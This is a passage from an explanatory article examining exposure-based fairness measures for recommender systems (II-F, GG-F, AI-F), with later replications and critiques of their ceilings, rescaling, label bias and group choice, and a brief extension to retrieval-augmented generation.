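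The top film has no films ahead of it, so its smooth rank is about 0. This fits the exposure formula that Diaz and colleagues use, γ^rank, because they number ranks from 0. The 2022 paper uses the same smooth rank with γ^(rank−1), which is for ranks that start at 1. As written, the formula makes every exposure 1.25 times too large. This does no harm if the code adds 1 to the rank or if the target has the same extra factor.

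A more serious problem is that probabilities spread over thousands of films are tiny compared with a τ of 0.1. In a catalogue of 3,706 films, a film with a probability of 1% must be among the top 100, but its smooth rank would be about 1,760. Diaz and colleagues avoided this kind of error by calculating exposure from the true ranks and using the smooth ranks only to work out the direction of each change. The 2022 paper does not mention this step, but anyone reimplementing the method would probably need it.

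The quantity to minimise was

loss = II-F + α · GG-F,

where α sets the weight of the group measure. GG-F would not work alone, because it contains only group averages. If the surgeon and the welder belong to the same user group and their jobs to the same pay group, a portal that always shows each of them the other's job has a GG-F of zero. II-F is the part of the loss that teaches the system what each person wants.

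A system with an II-F of zero also has a GG-F of zero, so the two goals do not conflict in principle. They compete only because no real recommender reaches an II-F of zero, and α determines which of the remaining errors training prioritizes.

Wu and colleagues trained on MovieLens100K, which has 100,000 interactions between users and films, and MovieLens1M, which has a million. They used 70% of each user's rated films for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and tried α at 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. As α increased from 0, GG-F at first fell sharply while II-F rose only a little. Between α = 0 and α = 1, the fall in GG-F was statistically significant on both datasets (p < 0.01), but the rise in II-F and the small drop in NDCG@50, which measures the quality of the first 50 recommendations, were not. *Reproducibility Study*, a later replication by Hu, Ranum and colleagues, confirmed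 the paper's central findings.

A loss in quality can be non-significant because it is small or because the test is too weak to distinguish it from chance. The strict threshold also favours the method, since a drop with a p-value of 0.03 would count as not significant. Wu and colleagues do not say whether their tests compared users or repeated training runs, and a test on a handful of runs could miss a sizeable loss. A confidence interval for the change in NDCG would show how large a loss the data can rule out.

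The baseline system, with α at 0, already trains on II-F, so the experiment measures the trade-off in adding a group goal to a system that already has an exposure goal. It does not show what a company would gain or lose by switching from an ordinary recommender.

Diaz and colleagues had earlier compared training methods for web search, using ten thousand queries. Training on expected exposure gave an area under the trade-off curve of 0.238, compared with 0.229 for two conventional methods. They also measured equal exposure for groups of web pages, using bands of PageRank, a score for how well linked a page is, as a stand-in for demographic groups. On this measure, the conventional methods reached 0.112 and 0.108, training on individual exposure reached 0.141, and training on group exposure reached 0.178. The gains suggest that a system does better on group exposure if it is trained for it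 directly.

These trade-offs help some people and hurt others. When a system adds randomness, users get somewhat less relevant recommendations, but more items get seen, which benefits whoever made them. Giving more weight to GG-F helps groups, such as women whose exposure to a genre was off target on average, but hurts individual users and films whose own exposure moves further from its target. The reported NDCG is an average over all users, so it does not show whether one group had most of the loss in relevance. Since the item groups were film genres, the experiments did not test whether the method can help a disadvantaged group of film-makers or employers.

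## How far can the measures be trusted in practice?

Hu, Ranum and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility study of Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, reproduced the 2022 paper's main results on several datasets, including the training behaviour, the improvements in fairness and the comparisons with baselines. They also documented implementation details missing from the original paper and a sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Anyone who applies the method to new data will therefore probably need to tune them again.

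A successful replication is only weak evidence that a system with a lower score treats anyone more fairly. Whether it does depends on how the measures respond to different kinds of recommendations, and on the labels and groups used to compute them.

### What II-F and AI-F respond to

In 2024, Rampisela and colleagues tested II-F and AI-F, but not the four measures that involve groups, because they were studying fairness to individual items. They used data on music, beauty products, short videos and films, and trained four recommenders on each dataset. They evaluated each recommender with and without a re-ranker, which took a user's top 25 items and moved up those that few other users were seeing. This gave eight systems per dataset, which they ranked by each measure.

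They compared these rankings with two kinds of simpler measure. Relevance measures, such as NDCG, score how well the lists match what users want. Evenness measures, such as the Gini index, score how equally the system spreads exposure over the catalogue, whether or not anyone wants the items.

II-F and two similar measures correlated more closely with relevance measures (rank correlations of 0.57 to 1) than with evenness measures (−0.79 to 0.14). AI-F's correlations with evenness measures were mostly strong, while those with relevance measures ran from −0.64 to 0. Rampisela and colleagues discourage using II-F alongside ordinary relevance measures because it adds little to them. They would replace AI-F with an evenness measure, which is quicker to compute and needs no relevance labels.

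The result for II-F has a simple explanation, which the study does not give. It describes no sampling of rankings, so each system apparently gave each user one fixed list of ten items. All such lists have the same disparity. Under the study's convention, a user's relevant items all have the same target t and the other items have a target of zero. The user's total squared deviation is therefore

a constant − 2t × (the total exposure of the relevant items in the list).

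Apart from a scaling factor, the quantity in brackets is rank-biased precision, a standard relevance measure. So on fixed lists, II-F is a relevance measure by construction and was almost certain to agree with the others. The part of II-F that rewards a system for sharing exposure can vary only when the rankings are random. The study gives a good reason not to use II-F on fixed lists, but little evidence about the randomised systems that Diaz and colleagues designed the measure for.

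AI-F behaves differently because it averages exposure over users before squaring. The beauty dataset has 791 products. The squares of the products' average exposures add up to about 2.75 if every user sees the same ten products, but to about 0.025 if the system spreads the same total exposure evenly over all 791. This difference can easily outweigh any gain from showing products to the right people.

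Rampisela and colleagues conclude that no joint measure reliably accounts for both relevance and fairness. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), returns to the same results and limits this conclusion to cases where fairness depends purely on exposure. Evenness measures such as the Gini index require the same exposure for a product that nobody wants as for one that many people want, but equal expected exposure does not. Someone who thinks exposure should follow relevance therefore has less reason to be troubled by a low correlation with the Gini index.

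### Why bad systems get tiny scores

On the beauty dataset, all eight systems made very poor recommendations. Their NDCG was between 0.002 and 0.011, where 1 is a perfect list. Yet they all had an II-F of 0.006, which looks almost perfectly fair because the measure nominally runs from 0 (fairest) to 1.

The score is tiny because II-F has a low ceiling, which one can work out from its definition. For one user, the sum of (E − E*)² over all items is at most the sum of E² plus the sum of E*², since exposures are never negative. Under RBP, the squared exposures in a fixed list add up to less than

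1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

Randomising the list can only lower this sum, and the target exposures obey the same limit because they are averages over rankings. Dividing by the number of items, n, gives

II-F < 2/((1 − γ²)n).

With γ = 0.8 and 791 products, the score cannot exceed about 0.007, so 0.006 is close to the worst possible. For example, for a user with three relevant products, a list of ten irrelevant ones scores 0.0060, while the best fixed list of ten scores about 0.0010.

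The highest possible II-F score falls as the catalogue grows because II-F averages over every item, including the great majority that the user neither sees nor wants. If a shop doubled its catalogue by adding products that it never showed and nobody wanted, its II-F would halve without any change in its recommendations. Comparing II-F across catalogues of different sizes, or setting one threshold for an acceptable score, therefore makes no sense.

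Group measures can shrink even more. With γ at 0.8, the total exposure in a long list is about 5. Suppose a film site gives every user 1 unit too much exposure to a genre with 500 films. That excess is a fifth of the total, but the average deviation per film is only 0.002, and its square is 0.000004. The weight α that Wu and colleagues put on GG-F in training therefore has no natural scale, so a value of 10 does not mean that group fairness matters ten times as much as individual fairness.

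### What rescaling fixes and what it loses

The simplest fix is to divide every II-F score by the ceiling. This keeps the order of systems on a dataset the same and turns 0.006 into about 0.85. Rampisela goes further and rescales each user's score separately, so that the best possible fixed list gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The eight scores on the beauty dataset then range from 0.989 to 0.998. On the film dataset, where every system's II-F score had rounded to 0.000, they range from 0.828 to 0.908.

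Rampisela found the same contrast in an artificial test, which started with 1,000 users who all saw the same ten items. These items were relevant to only one of those users. Rampisela then replaced them step by step with relevant items that nobody else was seeing. The rescaled II-F fell from 1 to 0, as expected. The original II-F also improved, but it stayed below 0.0015 throughout. Its scores do contain information about the systems, but the differences are so small that rounding to three decimals removes most of it.

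Rescaling II-F separately for each user can change how systems rank, because it changes how much each user counts. Before dividing by n, the scores of the best and worst lists differ by 2 for a user with one relevant item and by about 4.5 for a user with six. The original II-F so gives the second user more than twice as much influence, while the rescaled version gives both the same. The two versions ranked the systems identically on three of the four datasets, but not on the beauty dataset.

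More seriously, the rescaling hides the problem that expected exposure was meant to detect. Suppose there are three items, two of them equally relevant, and the system shows a list of two. The relevant items get exposures of 1 and 0.8, although each should get 0.9. As Rampisela notes, the lowest II-F that a single fixed list can reach is 0.007. Alternating the order of the two relevant items lowers it to 0.

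The 0.007 comes from always putting the same item first, which is the kind of unfairness that Diaz and colleagues wanted to measure. The thesis treats it as a flaw because even the best list cannot get a perfect score. After the rescaling, a system that breaks the tie the same way every time gets a perfect 0, and one that alternates would score slightly below 0. Rampisela restricts the correction to fixed rankings for mathematical reasons, and it should not be used for randomised systems, where dividing by the common ceiling is safer.

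### Measuring the distance to the best trade-off

In 2025 the four researchers behind the 2024 study proposed an alternative to joint measures, and they tested it further in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026). The method starts from a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither fairness nor relevance can improve without the other getting worse. An algorithm approximates this frontier by first using the test labels to build the most relevant recommendations possible. It then repeatedly replaces the most frequently shown item with one that few users see, recording the relevance and evenness scores as it goes.

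The evaluator picks a point on this frontier, such as its midpoint, and measures how far each system's two scores are from it. A parameter moves the point towards relevance or fairness. Computing the exact frontier for a real dataset would take far too long, so the researchers checked the algorithm on samples of two to five users. It found the exact frontier in at least 93% of the samples from each dataset.

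The researchers then ranked 16 systems on each of six datasets. II-F mostly had a weak or negative correlation with the new distance. AI-F agreed with it most closely, but the agreement varied widely. With NDCG and entropy (another evenness measure) as the two scores, its correlation was 0.9 on the beauty data and 0.07 on the music data. The researchers advise against using any of the joint measures they tested, including II-F and AI-F, to judge the trade-off between fairness and relevance.

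This is good advice for someone who wants even exposure across the catalogue. It is weaker as a verdict on II-F, because the distance is based on a different idea of fairness. The study also covers only one round of recommendations and leaves out methods that need random rankings, including the one Wu and colleagues proposed.

The distance also has a weakness when all the systems are about equally bad at relevance. On the video data, NDCG ranged only from 0.009 to 0.038, while entropy ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. The ranking then depends almost entirely on evenness, and changing the weight between the two goals has little effect. An evaluator would notice this by looking at the relevance and fairness scores separately, as Rampisela and colleagues had already recommended in 2024.

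### Labels that are missing or biased

Comparing exposure with relevance requires knowing which items are relevant to each user, including items the system never showed. Most datasets record only a small fraction of the relevant items. In their training experiments, Wu and colleagues treated a film as relevant to a user if that user had rated it, and as irrelevant otherwise. A film that someone would have loved but never came across therefore had the same target as one they would have hated.

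Missing labels change the target even for correctly labelled items. With γ at 0.8, a user's only relevant item has a target of 1. If a second item turns out to be relevant, the target for each is 0.9. Rampisela tested the effect by relabelling up to ten items per user as relevant, all from outside the top ten. The rescaled II-F generally got worse, even though the recommendations had not changed. Scores changed less on the film data, where the median user had 46 relevant items in the test set, than on the other datasets, where the median was 8 or less.

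Random gaps in the labels add noise, but historical bias can make discrimination look fair. Wu and colleagues warn of this "bias-in-bias-out". Suppose a job portal has five well-paid and five badly paid openings and shows one at a time. Past clicks mark three well-paid jobs and one badly paid one as relevant to each man, and one well-paid and three badly paid as relevant to each woman. Under the resulting target, men see a well-paid job 75% of the time and women 25%. A portal that reproduces this split exactly has a GG-F of zero.

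For cases like this, Wu and colleagues suggest that GG-F might use random exposure as its target. Women and men should then each see a well-paid job half the time, and the same portal scores 0.0025. This removes the biased labels from the group measure, but also the accurate ones. GG-F becomes identical to its disparity component, so a portal could get a perfect score by shuffling all its jobs. If the evaluator grouped users by profession, the portal would score worse for showing surgical posts mainly to surgeons.

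The change also makes II-F and GG-F conflict, which they did not do when they had the same target. In the example, II-F is zero against the click-based target but GG-F is 0.0025 against the random one, so no system can bring both measures to zero. Training on their sum would require deciding how much to trust the clicks.

### Which groups to compare

The formulas accept any groups, including meaningless ones. Wu and colleagues say the choice of groups should draw on history, social context and scholarship on socioeconomic justice. For a job portal, for instance, the history of pay discrimination by gender and race is a reason to group applicants by those attributes and jobs by salary.

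They could not follow this advice very far in their own experiments, because they had to use film genres in place of kinds of job. If women see fewer war films than men, the system may be stereotyping them or responding to what they like. Neither the ratings nor GG-F can show which explanation is right. Even a correct measurement would not reveal much about employment, where qualifications matter as well as tastes and a missed recommendation can cost someone income.

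Grouping people by one attribute at a time can also hide harm to those who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Imagine four equally large groups of applicants, whose average exposure to well-paid jobs differs from the target as follows:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| White applicants | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For these jobs, GG-F detects no deviation when it groups applicants by gender alone or by race alone. When it uses the four combinations of gender and race, each deviation contributes 0.04 to the average.

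Wu and colleagues note that their formulas allow attributes to be combined, but they did not analyse whether the measures are adequate for intersectional fairness, which concerns people who belong to several marginalised groups at once. Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each, so a few people's recommendations can have a large effect on GG-F.

### Expected exposure in retrieval-augmented generation

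Wu and colleagues expected their measures to work for search too, with queries in place of users. Diaz has since applied the underlying framework to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer using documents that a search system has found. The ranking determines which documents the model receives, and so whose work can influence the answer.

*Towards Fair RAG* (To Eun Kim and Diaz, 2024) used random rankings to spread exposure among useful documents and measured the effect on the model's output across seven datasets. Fairer rankings often kept output quality as high as before, and in many cases improved it. The study covers fairness to documents and their providers but does not compare groups of users, so it extends the 2020 framework rather than the two-sided measures of 2022.
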